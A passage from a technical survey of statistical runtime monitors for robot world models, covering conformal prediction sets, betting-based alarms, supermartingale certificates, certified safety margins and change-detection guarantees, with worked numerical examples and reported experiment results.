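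The radius takes 19 misses to grow from 1.3 cm to the 3 cm needed on ice. A larger step size would speed this up but make the radius fluctuate more in normal driving. Angelopoulos and his co-authors usually set the step size to a tenth of the largest recent error. They also add a term for accumulated misses and a second model that forecasts the next errors. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several such controllers instead of relying on a single setting.

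*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that, with a constant step size, the coverage of individual sets keeps returning to 0% and to 100% even when the data are independent draws from one distribution, although the average coverage is right. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, such as *t*^(−0.6), the radius converges to the correct value for such data, and the long-run guarantee for arbitrary data still holds.

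But a shrinking step size also slows the response to a real change. With a step size of *t*^(−0.6) cm, if the robot met ice after 10,000 steps, the radius would need about 480 more steps to reach 3 cm. The researchers suggest resetting the step size when the distribution seems to have shifted, which requires another way to detect the shift.

### Good coverage from a bad model

Suppose every calibration error is below 2.5 cm, the calibration set stays fixed, and the robot drives onto ice where every error is about 3 cm. Adaptive conformal inference misses twelve times in a row, which lowers the working level from 0.1 to −0.008. The prediction set then includes every possible position. Nine hits raise the level to 0.001, the set becomes finite, and the next step misses. This cycle repeats for as long as the robot stays on the ice. Coverage over each cycle is exactly 90%, but a planner can't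 use any of the sets because each one either includes every position or misses the true one.

In practice, new errors usually join the calibration set, so the radius would grow to about 3 cm instead. Coverage would again return to 90%, and the only lasting sign of the ice would be the larger radius. If the errors grow slowly, there may be no initial burst of misses.

Something similar happened with real forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani used as a test. The official ensemble's 80% intervals missed eight times in ten weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21, because the ensemble kept predicting too few deaths. Their corrected intervals missed only three times. The correction helps anyone who uses the intervals, but it makes coverage a weaker warning that the ensemble was wrong.

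An operator can use the radius itself as a warning signal and might reasonably investigate when it doubles. This rule has no false-alarm guarantee, because the coverage theorem does not limit how often the radius doubles when nothing has changed.

### Online sets in planning and control

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, used online conformal prediction to fly a simulated quadcopter through wind. A neural network predicted the aerodynamic forces and kept learning in flight. The controller surrounded each planned path with a tube of possible deviations and kept the tube clear of obstacles. Online conformal prediction set the tube's width from the largest gap between predicted and measured motion that had built up over the previous planning horizon.

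A plan's outcome is known only once its horizon has passed, so the method keeps one threshold for each step of the horizon and updates them in turn. The theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the quadcopter stays safe over at least 90% of planning horizons, provided that the controller can always find a feasible plan and the unmodelled force changes no faster than a known rate.

| Setting | Share of time the bound covered the true disturbance | Result |
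|---|---|---|
| Network keeps learning | 98.77% | Flew through a narrow gap |
| Network frozen | 94.0% | Tube too wide for the gap |
| Disturbance observer instead of conformal bound | 50% | Hit an obstacle |

The frozen network fitted the forces poorly, but its coverage was above the 90% target. A monitor that only checked coverage would have passed it, even though the tube had become too wide for the flight to be completed. The flight was planned to last five seconds at 20 control steps per second, which allows only about ten updates for each of the ten thresholds. That is too few for the long-run theorem to explain much of the measured coverage.

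Cao and Bansal's safety filter uses adaptive conformal inference to set a radius around a world model's predicted internal state. The filter looks for the least safe state within that radius and overrides the planned action if that state is too dangerous. Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a value calculated from calibration trajectories to stop it from growing without limit.

Their theorem combines the long-run bound with this cap. In the hardware experiments, this means that with probability at least 75%, errors exceed the radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/*T* of the *T* steps, or 56% over ten seconds at 15 steps per second. The theorem also assumes that the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, which a change in dynamics would violate. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. By contrast, the e-value margins of Trakas and colleagues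 limit the probability of ever certifying a margin that is too small.

The experimental results are more encouraging than the theorem. Cao and Bansal compared four filters in a total of 480 runs, which replayed recordings of a robot arm using a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were out of date, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best rival. In simulation, their filter had the highest success rate under shifted conditions, though a rival had fewer failures because it often stalled the robot. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, which fits the arm's control rate.

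### Betting on the misses of a frozen set

To get a valid alarm, an engineer can fix the radius before deployment and bet on the misses. The null hypothesis is that the next state misses the set with probability at most 0.1 at every step, given the past. If the real miss rate is 0.2, the best bet multiplies wealth by 0.2/0.1 = 2 after a miss and by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 after a hit. The growth rate is

0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044,

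so wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps, or just under seven seconds. On ice, where every step misses, five steps are enough because 2⁵ = 32.

As long as the miss probability stays at or below 0.1, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, no matter how the errors depend on one another. If the new miss rate is unknown, the gambler can use a mixture of stakes or learn the stake from past outcomes, as *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) does to detect when a vision system loses the object it is tracking.

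The same bet is not valid on sets that keep adapting. With a correct model and a step size of 0.01, the working error level varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The miss probability is therefore above 0.1 about half the time, which makes the null hypothesis false even though nothing has changed. Adaptation also removes the evidence of a real change by bringing the miss rate back to about 0.1. With at most 111 misses in 1,000 steps, the bet above would end with a log-wealth of −28 or less. A sudden change could still trigger an alarm through its first burst of misses, but a gradual one might not. The planner can use adaptive sets as long as the monitor keeps a frozen one.

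Reducing each error to a hit or a miss discards a lot of information. On the wet ground of the running example, the robot falls short by 0.4 cm on average, which raises the miss rate of a symmetric 90% set only from 10% to 14%. The best bet on misses then takes about 340 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 24 for the likelihood-ratio bet. With a one-sided set that limits only the shortfall, the miss rate would be 22% and the alarm would come after about 50 steps. The advantage of using only hits and misses is that the test doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution.

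### Luck in the calibration set

The 90% coverage of a split conformal set is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, but a monitor uses only one. Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, distinguish this average from the coverage given a single calibration set, which follows a beta distribution if the errors are independent and continuous. With 100 calibration errors and a 90% target, the standard deviation of this coverage is about three percentage points.

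So the true miss rate is above 10% for about 45% of calibration sets, even if the robot and its surroundings never change. As with the fixed reference set earlier, a gambler can learn this bias and raise a needless alarm. If the true rate is 13%, which is one standard deviation too high, the alarm takes roughly 650 steps.

The null hypothesis must therefore permit a higher miss rate. The engineer can choose one that the true rate stays below for 99% of calibration sets. An alarm threshold of 25 then keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, as with the conditional conformal martingale. The table shows how much this slows detection when the true miss rate rises to 0.2.

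| Calibration errors | Standard deviation of the true miss rate | Permitted miss rate | Steps to alarm at a real rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 0.18 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.123 | 135 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.107 | 87 |

With 100 calibration errors, the 67 steps become four minutes of driving. More calibration data is worth collecting, but consecutive errors from one drive are often correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent errors.

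The other way to create slack is to widen the set. Lindemann and Deshmukh subtract √(ln(1/β)/(2*k*)) from the target miss rate before choosing the radius, where *k* is the number of calibration errors and β is the permitted chance that the set's miss rate exceeds the original target. For β = 0.01, 1,000 errors lower the target from 0.1 to 0.052. With only 100 errors, the adjusted target is negative, so the formula gives no finite set. With the exact beta distribution, the 97th smallest of 100 errors is a large enough radius.

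Other recent work makes similar allowances. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) gives the usual guarantee on average coverage and also a lower bound on coverage that holds for most calibration sets. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) adds a preset tolerance to the nominal miss rate before it monitors misses.

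### More misses without a change in dynamics

Even a perfectly calibrated frozen set can miss too often when the robot behaves differently. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, used 192 one-step transitions from a real robot arm and a fixed world model. They drew calibration transitions mostly from small arm movements and test transitions mostly from large ones, where the model's errors were larger. Under the strongest shift, the 90% sets covered only 55.0% of the test transitions. At a miss rate of 45%, the best bet reaches a wealth of 20 in about seven steps, although neither the arm nor the model has changed.

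When Mittal and Gupta reweighted the calibration errors to match the new mix of movements, coverage returned to about 91%. But reweighting reduced the effective sample size from 500 errors to about 73, so coverage depended more on which errors happened to be in the calibration set. Capping each weight at five, a common way to limit this reduction, left coverage at 83.8%. Mittal and Gupta knew the true weights because they had created the shift, and they sampled transitions independently instead of following the arm through time.

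A change of terrain can have the same effect even if the policy stays the same. Suppose a fixed set misses 4% of the time on smooth ground and 16% on rough ground, and the calibration data contain equal amounts of both. Its average miss rate is 10%, but a long stretch of rough ground would trigger an alarm after about 17 seconds. The engineer can give each terrain its own radius, or base the permitted miss rate on the roughest ground the robot normally meets.

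### Searching for drift in blocks of misses

The reverse problem occurs when a period of high coverage hides a period of low coverage. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) illustrates this with an error distribution that moves smoothly back and forth. Coverage is above the target at some times and below it at others, so the deviations can cancel if the monitor adds them up from a single starting point.

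Suppose a robot drives 1,000 steps on smooth ground without a miss and then 500 steps on rough ground with 150 misses. Over all 1,500 steps, the miss rate is exactly the permitted 10%. But counting only from step 1,001, there are 150 misses where 50 were expected.

Their algorithm, DriftOCP, therefore checks every possible starting point within the current round. For each block of consecutive steps, it computes the difference between the observed and expected number of misses and divides it by the square root of the block's length. In the example, the rough stretch gives 100/√500 ≈ 4.5. If this ratio exceeds a set limit for any block, DriftOCP declares a drift and starts a new stage of calibration. Otherwise, it recalibrates after rounds of 3, 9, 27 steps and so on. It keeps the error threshold fixed within each round, so the misses can accumulate.

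Liang and colleagues judge the algorithm by its regret, which is the sum over all steps of the expected absolute difference between the target coverage and the set's true coverage given the past data. This measure can detect sets whose coverage is right only on average. For example, a method that outputs only empty sets and sets that include everything can have perfect long-run coverage, but its regret grows by at least 0.1 per step for a 90% target. With *N* abrupt changes in *T* steps, DriftOCP's regret is at most of order √((*N* + 1)*T*), up to logarithmic factors, and no method of this type can do better in the worst case.

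DriftOCP was compared with adaptive conformal inference over 10,000 simulated steps. In one test, the noise level jumped from 0.5 to 2.0 and then to 3.5. With large constant step sizes, adaptive conformal inference adjusted quickly but gave unstable sets in quiet periods, while with small or shrinking ones it lagged behind the changes. DriftOCP's regret was comparable to that of the best step size for each test, which a user could not have known beforehand.

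DriftOCP has weaknesses as a monitor, though. Its theorem limits regret, but an operator cannot use it to set a 5% chance of a false alarm over an unlimited run. The theorem also requires independent observations. Its threshold is so high that, for a 90% target, the algorithm could not declare a drift in the first 10,000 steps even if every step were a miss. Liang and colleagues used a threshold of 4 in their simulations. Even then, declaring a drift takes 20 misses in a row, or about 1,600 steps at a miss rate of 0.2, compared with 67 steps for the bet on a frozen set with a known 10% miss rate.

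## Testing only for mismatch that affects safety

A bet on prediction-set misses treats all misses alike. A miss that leaves a robot 3 cm closer to a wall than predicted counts the same as one that leaves it 3 cm further away, though only the first puts it at risk of a collision. A monitor can instead test a consequence of the model, such as "the robot rarely gets much closer to an obstacle than predicted". Errors that don't make this consequence false then cause no alarm, however large. But an engineer has to choose the consequence in advance, and the monitor gives no information about any other.

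### Putting a limit on a loss

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed this idea in 2021 as risk tracking, which aims to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Their test raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on a model's average loss since deployment exceeds an upper confidence bound on its average loss before deployment by more than a chosen tolerance.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a bet to test the stricter null hypothesis that the expected loss, given the past, is at most ε on every step. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, but its distribution may change in any way. The bet is the same as in the earlier test for steady drift, with the loss *z* in place of the signed error, so each step multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(*z* − ε).

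For a robot, the loss could be the amount by which it ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted, divided by 10 cm and capped at 1, with a loss of 0 whenever no obstacle is within a metre. With ε = 0.1, the monitor tolerates an average shortfall of 1 cm. Thick grass in an open field produces no loss, so it can't cause an alarm. If the robot slides 3 cm closer to a wall than predicted on every step, the loss is 0.3. With λ = 2, wealth grows by a factor of 1.4 per step and reaches 20 after nine steps.

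The same stake would shrink the gambler's wealth by 20% per step in the field. But the gambler may check the robot's position before choosing the stake, and can bet nothing when no obstacle is near.

A model can meet a limit on its average expected loss while exceeding that limit at some steps. Suppose the expected loss is 0.05 for 900 steps and 0.4 for the next 100. The average is 0.085, so the null hypothesis that the average is at most 0.1 is true. The null hypothesis that the expected loss is at most 0.1 at every step is false from step 901. If each loss is either 0 or 1, a gambler who starts betting against this second hypothesis at step 901 with the best stake reaches a wealth of 20 after about ten steps.

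Timans and colleagues applied their test to outlier detection and prediction sets, where a threshold controls how cautious the system is. They run one test per candidate threshold and keep the thresholds that no test has rejected. If none remain, no threshold can repair the model. The false-alarm limit holds over time for each threshold separately, but it does not cover a system that keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

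### What a supermartingale certificate claims

The loss on one step doesn't show whether the robot will be safe in the long run, but a supermartingale certificate connects the two. The certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state, with a limit on how that number may change on average from one step to the next.

A barrier certificate is a safety function whose starting value is an upper bound on the probability that the system ever leaves its safe region. The bound follows from Ville's inequality because the function is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and must not rise on average over time.

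Cao and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand. The state *x* starts between −0.4 and 0.4, and the safe region runs from −1 to 1. Each step multiplies *x*(1 − *x*²) by a random factor, uniform between −1 and 2, to give the next state. The certificate is *x*². The square of the factor averages exactly 1, so the expected next value of the certificate is *x*²(1 − *x*²)², which is never more than *x*² in the safe region. From *x* = 0.4, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is therefore at most 0.16. The actual probability is zero, because no step from inside the region can end more than 0.77 from zero, so the upper bound from a certificate can be very loose.

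Other certificates concern progress instead of safety. A ranking supermartingale assigns each state a number that must fall by some minimum amount on average at each step until the system reaches its target, which implies that the system eventually gets there.

Engineers normally prove these conditions from a model of the dynamics, but a monitor can test them directly on the real system by measuring how much the certificate's value changes at each transition.

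### A robot on a hill

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) explains its monitor with a robot that starts at a distance of 10 from its target. Each step moves it forward by 0.01, or backward by 0.01 if it slips. On flat ground it slips a quarter of the time, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. The certificate is the distance to the target, and its condition requires this distance to fall by at least 0.005 per step on average.

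A hill between positions 7 and 3 makes slips more likely. The slip probability rises linearly to 0.25 + *a* at position 5 and then falls back. For any positive *a*, the condition fails everywhere on the hill.

To bet against the condition, the monitor turns each change in the certificate into a score. It subtracts the allowed change and divides by a number large enough to keep the score from falling below −1:

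score = (change in distance + 0.005) / 0.02.

A slip scores 0.75 and a forward step scores −0.25. The average score is zero on flat ground and equals the excess slip probability on the hill. The monitor multiplies wealth by 1 + λ × score, with λ between 0 and 1.

With *a* = 0.1, the robot slips 35% of the time at the steepest point, where the best bet would take about 120 steps to reach a wealth of 20. The robot still climbs there at three fifths of its normal speed, and the whole journey takes only about 12% longer than planned. The alarm would be correct even though the robot will still arrive, because the certificate's condition has failed.

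The score in this example uses the fact that each step moves the robot by exactly 0.01. If the step size is unknown, the monitor can use only the fact that distance cannot fall below zero. It must then divide by the current distance, and it cannot include the required fall of 0.005 in the score, because the condition requires no further fall once the robot has arrived.

At position 5, these cautious scores are +0.002 for a slip and −0.002 for a forward step. They average above zero only if the robot slips more than half the time, so a hill with *a* = 0.1 would never be detectable. Even if the robot slipped 75% of the time, these scores would take about 3,000 steps to raise an alarm with a stake of 1. With the same stake, the better-informed scores would take about nine steps.

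### Betting on nearby states

A certificate can fail in one region and hold by a wide margin everywhere else. The good scores may then outweigh the bad ones over a whole run, in which case a gambler who bets on the overall average stakes nothing.

Giacobbe and colleagues therefore use "experts" that predict the next score mainly from past scores at nearby states. Suppose the robot has slipped on 4 of 10 earlier visits to states near its current one, but on only a quarter of all steps. The overall average score is zero, while the nearby scores average 0.15. The bet that would have made capital grow fastest on those ten scores is 0.8. A more cautious rule, which maximises a simpler lower bound on that growth, bets 0.29. Temporal experts do the same with recent scores. The monitor splits its capital among experts that define "near" or "recent" differently, and keeps some in reserve for accounts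 it opens later.

The false-alarm guarantee has a precise form. Let *Eₖ* be the expected change in the certificate over step *k*, given the past, minus the change that the condition allows. Then

P(an alarm occurs, and *Eₖ* ≤ 0 on every step before it) ≤ δ.

If the condition holds throughout the run, the probability of any alarm is at most δ. But once the condition has failed on a single step, no later alarm counts as false, even if the failure was tiny and chance caused the alarm an hour later.

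The table shows results for three control problems in which Giacobbe and colleagues could calculate exactly when the condition failed. Each setting had 50 runs, and δ was 0.05. The uniform monitor gives equal weight to all the past scores it keeps. Delays are medians and are shown only where at least half the runs had an alarm.

| Setting | Steps on which the condition failed | Uniform monitor | Spatial monitor |
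|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 alarms | 50 alarms, 3,043 steps |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 alarms | 50 alarms, 732 steps |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 alarms | 0 alarms |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 alarms | 34 alarms, 28,507 steps |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 alarms | 16 alarms |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 alarms, 2,241 steps | 50 alarms, 2,264 steps |

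Across all 18 control settings, the spatial monitor raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, the uniform one in 29.7% and the temporal one in 28.2%. The spatial monitor gains its advantage on systems that keep returning to the region where the violation occurs. In an artificial test with a violation that never stopped, the uniform monitor took 2,126 steps to raise an alarm and the mixture of spatial experts took 3,351, because it had to learn about the same violation separately in different places.

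In the fifth row, the condition failed on every step, but most runs still ended without an alarm because the average score was only about 0.01. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a cautious upper limit on detection time that grows with the inverse square of the average score. For an average score of 0.038, as in the last row, the limit is about 33,000 steps for a 95% chance of detection, even for a gambler who has all the capital on the right stake from the start.

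They also tested 16 neural controllers with learned certificates under changed dynamics. When the certificate was required only not to rise on average, the spatial monitor raised alarms in 43% of runs and the other two monitors in about 11%.

### Testing a barrier within an episode

Cao and colleagues monitor barrier certificates that a neural network learned from data. Their bet multiplies wealth by 1 + λ × (change in *B*), where *B* is the barrier's value. Since *B* cannot fall below zero, this factor stays nonnegative as long as λ is at most 1/*B*.

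Always betting this maximum makes wealth equal to the current value of *B* divided by its starting value, so the monitor simply raises an alarm when the barrier reaches 20 times its starting value. This works well when *B* starts at 0.01, because the alarm comes at 0.2. If *B* starts at 0.1, the alarm would come only at 2. Cao and colleagues set *B* to exactly 1 outside the safe region, so in that case the system could leave the region without an alarm.

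Their adaptive rule sets λ to the sum of recent changes divided by the sum of their squares, and bets nothing if the sum of changes is negative. Each step multiplies the weight of older changes by 0.92, which gives an effective window of about a dozen steps. Without this discounting, the sum of changes would be the current value minus the starting value. If the barrier fell from 0.30 to 0.10 and then climbed to 0.25, that sum would stay negative and the rule would bet nothing during the whole climb.

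Cao and colleagues compared the two rules from 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each. With the valid certificate *x*² and a threshold of 20, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% for the adaptive rule and 4.8% for the maximum bet. With each of two invalid certificates, the adaptive rule's alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of starting states, while the maximum bet's exceeded 5% from 18% of starting states with one certificate and 24% with the other.

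One of the invalid certificates was for an oscillator that began to receive extra pushes at step 100. With a stricter alarm threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the oscillator's runs, but the oscillator never left the safe region, so a safety certificate can be violated without harm.

### An adjustable alarm boundary

If an episode has a known maximum length *K*, the alarm threshold can vary over time. Cao and colleagues raise an alarm at step *t* when wealth reaches

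*a*^(*K* − *t*) / α.

With *a* = 1, this is the usual constant threshold. With *a* above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 1/α at the end. In the "patient" setting, with *K* = 400 and α = 0.05, it starts near 1,100 and falls to 20. This limits the probability of a false alarm to 0.7% up to step 200, and the limit reaches 5% only at the end. The patient monitor can never raise an alarm earlier than the ordinary one, so it is useful only if early false alarms are especially harmful.

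With *a* below 1, the threshold starts low and rises to 1/α, so the probability of a false alarm can exceed α. In the "impatient" setting, the threshold starts at 7.4 and that probability is at most 13.6%.

### Stopping a robot arm

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, the policy controlled a robot arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The safe region was a box around the workspace. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90° or pushing the hand with a constant force, and ran each fault 30 times. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints.

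Without the stop, the arm left the box in 83 of the 180 faulty runs. The table shows how many exits remained with the stop. Here α was 0.1 and *K* was 300.

| Boundary | Limit on false alarms | Runs with an alarm | Exits despite the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 27% | 137 | 19 |
| Constant | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Patient | 10% | 63 | 65 |

None of the 30 fault-free runs had an alarm under any boundary. The impatient boundary gave the best protection, but it starts at 3.7 and rises from there, so a constant threshold of 3.7 would never raise an alarm later. The constant threshold would also have the same guaranteed limit of 27% on the probability of a false alarm. An engineer who accepts more false alarms in return for speed might therefore do better to raise α and keep the threshold constant.

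When an alarm came before the arm left the box, the median warning under the impatient boundary was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. Some faults moved the arm out of the box within 35 to 39 steps, before there was enough evidence for an alarm. Stopping the arm also doesn't finish the task, and the policy completed 12 faulty runs without the stop and 10 with it. When Cao and colleagues used a few further faulty runs to correct the arm's commands, the policy completed 101 runs and the arm left the box once.

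The barrier was trained on only 20 fault-free runs per task, and nobody proved it valid, so an alarm could mean either that the arm has developed a fault or that the barrier was wrong from the start. The simulator also gave the barrier exact joint and object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

### Certifying a smaller safety margin

An absence of alarms is weak evidence of safety. With the reversed hypothesis of Trakas and colleagues, evidence accumulates when things go well.

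Their controller uses a function *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, and it limits how much *h* may shrink in one step. Higher values are safer here, the opposite of a barrier certificate. Because the model may be wrong, the controller keeps a margin *c* and accepts only actions for which the predicted *h*, minus *c*, stays within the limit. The real step then also stays within the limit if the real *h* is no more than *c* below the prediction. A smaller margin lets the robot take shorter or faster routes.

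For each candidate margin below the cautious one that the robot starts with, the null hypothesis is that the shortfall exceeds *c* with probability at least α on every step, given the past. The monitor multiplies its evidence by

1 + λ(α − *Z*),

where *Z* is 1 if the shortfall exceeded *c* and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a step without an exceedance multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and an exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. After 62 steps in a row without an exceedance, the evidence passes 20 and the monitor certifies the margin at δ = 0.05. Each exceedance along the way adds about 13 steps.

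Even with an all-or-nothing bet, the test would need 29 clean steps. By contrast, five misses in a row were enough to raise an alarm against a 10% miss rate in the earlier example. Evidence of good behaviour accumulates slowly because a system with a 10% risk also behaves well on most steps.

Trakas and colleagues test many margins at once without dividing δ among them. A shortfall that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one, so if all the tests use the same stakes, the evidence for a larger margin is always at least as high as for a smaller one. They prove that the chance of falsely certifying any margin is then at most δ. Timans and colleagues left this problem open for thresholds in general, and this result solves it for margins.

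### Carrying a certificate forward

Certifying a margin by rejecting the null shows only that the risk of exceeding it was below α on at least one step during the test. It doesn't identify the step or show that the risk is still low. In an example with simulated share prices, Trakas and colleagues certified a loss margin of 2.3% on day 725, and the risk of exceeding it later rose above α again.

To use a certificate now, the controller needs a bound on how much the risk can have grown. Trakas and colleagues assume that the current risk exceeds the risk on any step *s* of the test by at most

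*Lₓ* × (distance between the two states) + *Lᵤ* × (distance between the two actions) + Δ,

where *Lₓ* and *Lᵤ* are known constants and Δ limits how much the disturbances themselves have changed. The controller takes the largest value of this bound over the steps of the test. It may use the margin only if α plus this value is at most the final risk limit α₀.

In the simulations, α₀ was 0.30 and α was usually 0.25, which allows an increase of 0.05. The disturbance distribution could shift by at most 0.0005 per step, so the disturbance term alone reaches that limit 100 steps after a test starts. The controller therefore starts new tests at regular intervals and divides δ among them. In a variant with ten times as much drift and α = 0.20, the average margin was back to nearly the full cautious value.

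This assumption is the weak point for a robot that might meet ice. A certificate remains in use after a sudden change unless the assumed bounds already allow for it, whereas an alarm monitor requires no assumption about how fast the world can change. However, the bounds were generous in these simulations, and halving them caused no breach of the risk limit in 800 runs. Ignoring the possible increase altogether caused breaches in 5.5% to 20% of runs, depending on the environment and the drift.

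### The maze

The main test used a simulated wheeled robot in a 9-metre-square maze with walls and cones. A random displacement of up to 1 cm disturbed every step, and the cautious margin was also 1 cm. Trakas and colleagues compared their controller with adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking, which adjust the margin after each exceedance. They ran each method 200 times. The certified version below is the one with the tightest bounds, at δ = 0.20.

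| Method | Average margin (share of 1 cm) | Time to goal | Steps that broke the safety requirement | Runs in which the risk exceeded 30% at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious margin throughout | 1.00 | 54.4 s | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.22 | – | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Certified margins | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0.0% |

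The two conformal methods do far worse in the last column, which measures something they don't aim for. They try to keep the average exceedance rate near 30%, and a method that succeeds will usually have some steps with a risk above 30% and others below it. Each run has more than 200 steps, and a single step above the limit is enough for the run to count against the method. The risk here is the probability of exceeding the margin, which Trakas and colleagues calculated from the simulated disturbances, not the probability of a collision.

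The certified controller had nearly the same average margin and speed as quantile tracking, but it kept the risk below 30% on every step and broke the safety requirement on slightly fewer steps. This result depended on detailed knowledge of the obstacles' geometry. With the simplest bounds at the same settings, the average margin was 0.97 and the robot saved no time.

A limit of 30% per step is also very permissive. Trakas and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe region, and with these settings the bound reaches 100% five steps after the earliest possible certificate. All the certified robots still reached the goal without touching an obstacle, because exceeding the margin rarely leads to a collision.

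### What each result supports

Each of these tests supports a narrow conclusion, with its own error limit, and can miss a mismatch that matters for planning.

| Result | What it supports | A mismatch it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on a loss limit | The expected loss was above the limit on at least one step | A battery that drains faster than predicted, if the loss counts only clearance |
| Alarm on a certificate | The certificate's condition failed on at least one step | A crosswind that moves the robot between places with the same certificate value |
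| Certified margin | The risk of exceeding the margin was below α on at least one step of the test | Ice that the robot reaches after the test, if the assumed bounds do not allow for it |

All of them also miss errors in states that the robot never visits. A barrier certificate must satisfy its condition throughout the safe region, but the monitor tests it only along the robot's path. Cao and colleagues proved one of their learned barriers invalid by finding a single bad state, where the barrier's value was at most 0.127 and its expected next value was at least 0.132. A run that avoids that state and others like it provides no evidence against the certificate.

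With a planner, this gap can last indefinitely. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the robot would skid on a gravel path, so the planner always takes a longer route. The robot never drives on the gravel, so no transition contradicts the prediction. If the model instead wrongly predicts that an icy shortcut is safe, the error shows up the first time the planner chooses the shortcut.

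## Detecting a change that comes late in deployment

Most of the detection times given so far assume that the model is wrong from the first bet. But a robot may drive for hours on ground its model predicts well before it meets ice, and a test martingale that bets throughout those hours tends to lose wealth.

In the running example, the bet on a shift of 0.5 lowers log-wealth by 0.125 per step on average while the model is right, so log-wealth falls to about −125 after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. If the ground then turns wet, log-wealth rises by 0.125 per step on average and takes about 1,024 steps to reach 3, compared with 24 if the ground had been wet from the start. If the ground turned wet after an hour instead, the alarm would take about another hour.

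Spreading the bets in a continuous mixture over all shifts reduces the typical loss to about 3 in log-wealth over the same 1,000 steps, because the surviving capital is mostly in bets on tiny shifts. Those bets grow slowly once the ground is wet, so the alarm still takes about 260 steps.

### Two limits on false alarms

The monitors described so far limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Classical change detection instead sets a minimum for the average run length, the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed.

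A monitor cannot have both a finite average run length under a correct model and a false-alarm probability below 1. If the probability is at most 5%, for example, then at least 95% of unlimited runs with a correct model never have an alarm. The waiting time in those runs is infinite, so the average is too. A monitor with a finite average therefore eventually raises a false alarm in practically every run.

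A long average run length does not rule out early false alarms. A monitor that raises an alarm at step 1 in half of all runs, and at step 20,000 in the other half, has an average run length of about 10,000.

The limit on the probability of a false alarm suits a system that even one false alarm would seriously disrupt, such as a robot that shuts down until an engineer arrives. If an operator can check an alarm quickly and carry on, the average run length is a suitable criterion, but it has to be large. At ten steps per second, an average run length of 10,000 steps allows a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Allowing only one per eight-hour shift on average requires 288,000 steps.

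The 5% limit covers a run up to its first alarm. If the operator resets the test martingale to 1 after each false alarm, the chance of another is again at most 5%. The expected number of false alarms over an unlimited run is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.05² + …, or about 0.053.

Resets on a schedule weaken the guarantee much more. If wealth returns to 1 every morning, each day has a new false-alarm chance of up to 5%, and the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 days can reach 64%. The remaining guarantee is an average run length of at least 20 days. Carrying wealth over from one day to the next keeps the original guarantee, but the monitor then starts each day with any losses from earlier days.

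### A new gambler at every step

The monitor can avoid most of the loss by using PITMonitor's restarts, which work with any fair bets. At every step *k*, a new gambler starts betting with 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of the initial capital, which is held in cash until then. The threshold of 20 still limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%.

If the ground turns wet after 1,000 good steps, the gambler for step 1,001 has about a millionth of the initial capital but hasn't lost any of it. To bring the total to 20, this gambler's share must grow by a factor of about 20 million. The natural logarithm of that factor is 16.8, so the alarm takes about 135 steps instead of 1,024.

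If every gambler uses the same betting rule, the monitor only has to track the total wealth of the active gamblers. At each step it adds the new gambler's share to this total and multiplies the sum by the payoff.

### E-detectors

If the monitor only has to guarantee a minimum average run length, every new gambler can start with a full unit of capital. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) builds a general theory on this idea. An e-detector is a nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps up to that time, under every distribution in the null. The gamblers' total wealth is an e-detector because one unit of money enters at each step and, under the null, no bet makes a profit on average.

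The monitor raises an alarm when the e-detector reaches γ, so the e-detector's value at the alarm is at least γ. The average run length, which is the expected time to the alarm, is at least the e-detector's expected value at the alarm, so it is also at least γ.

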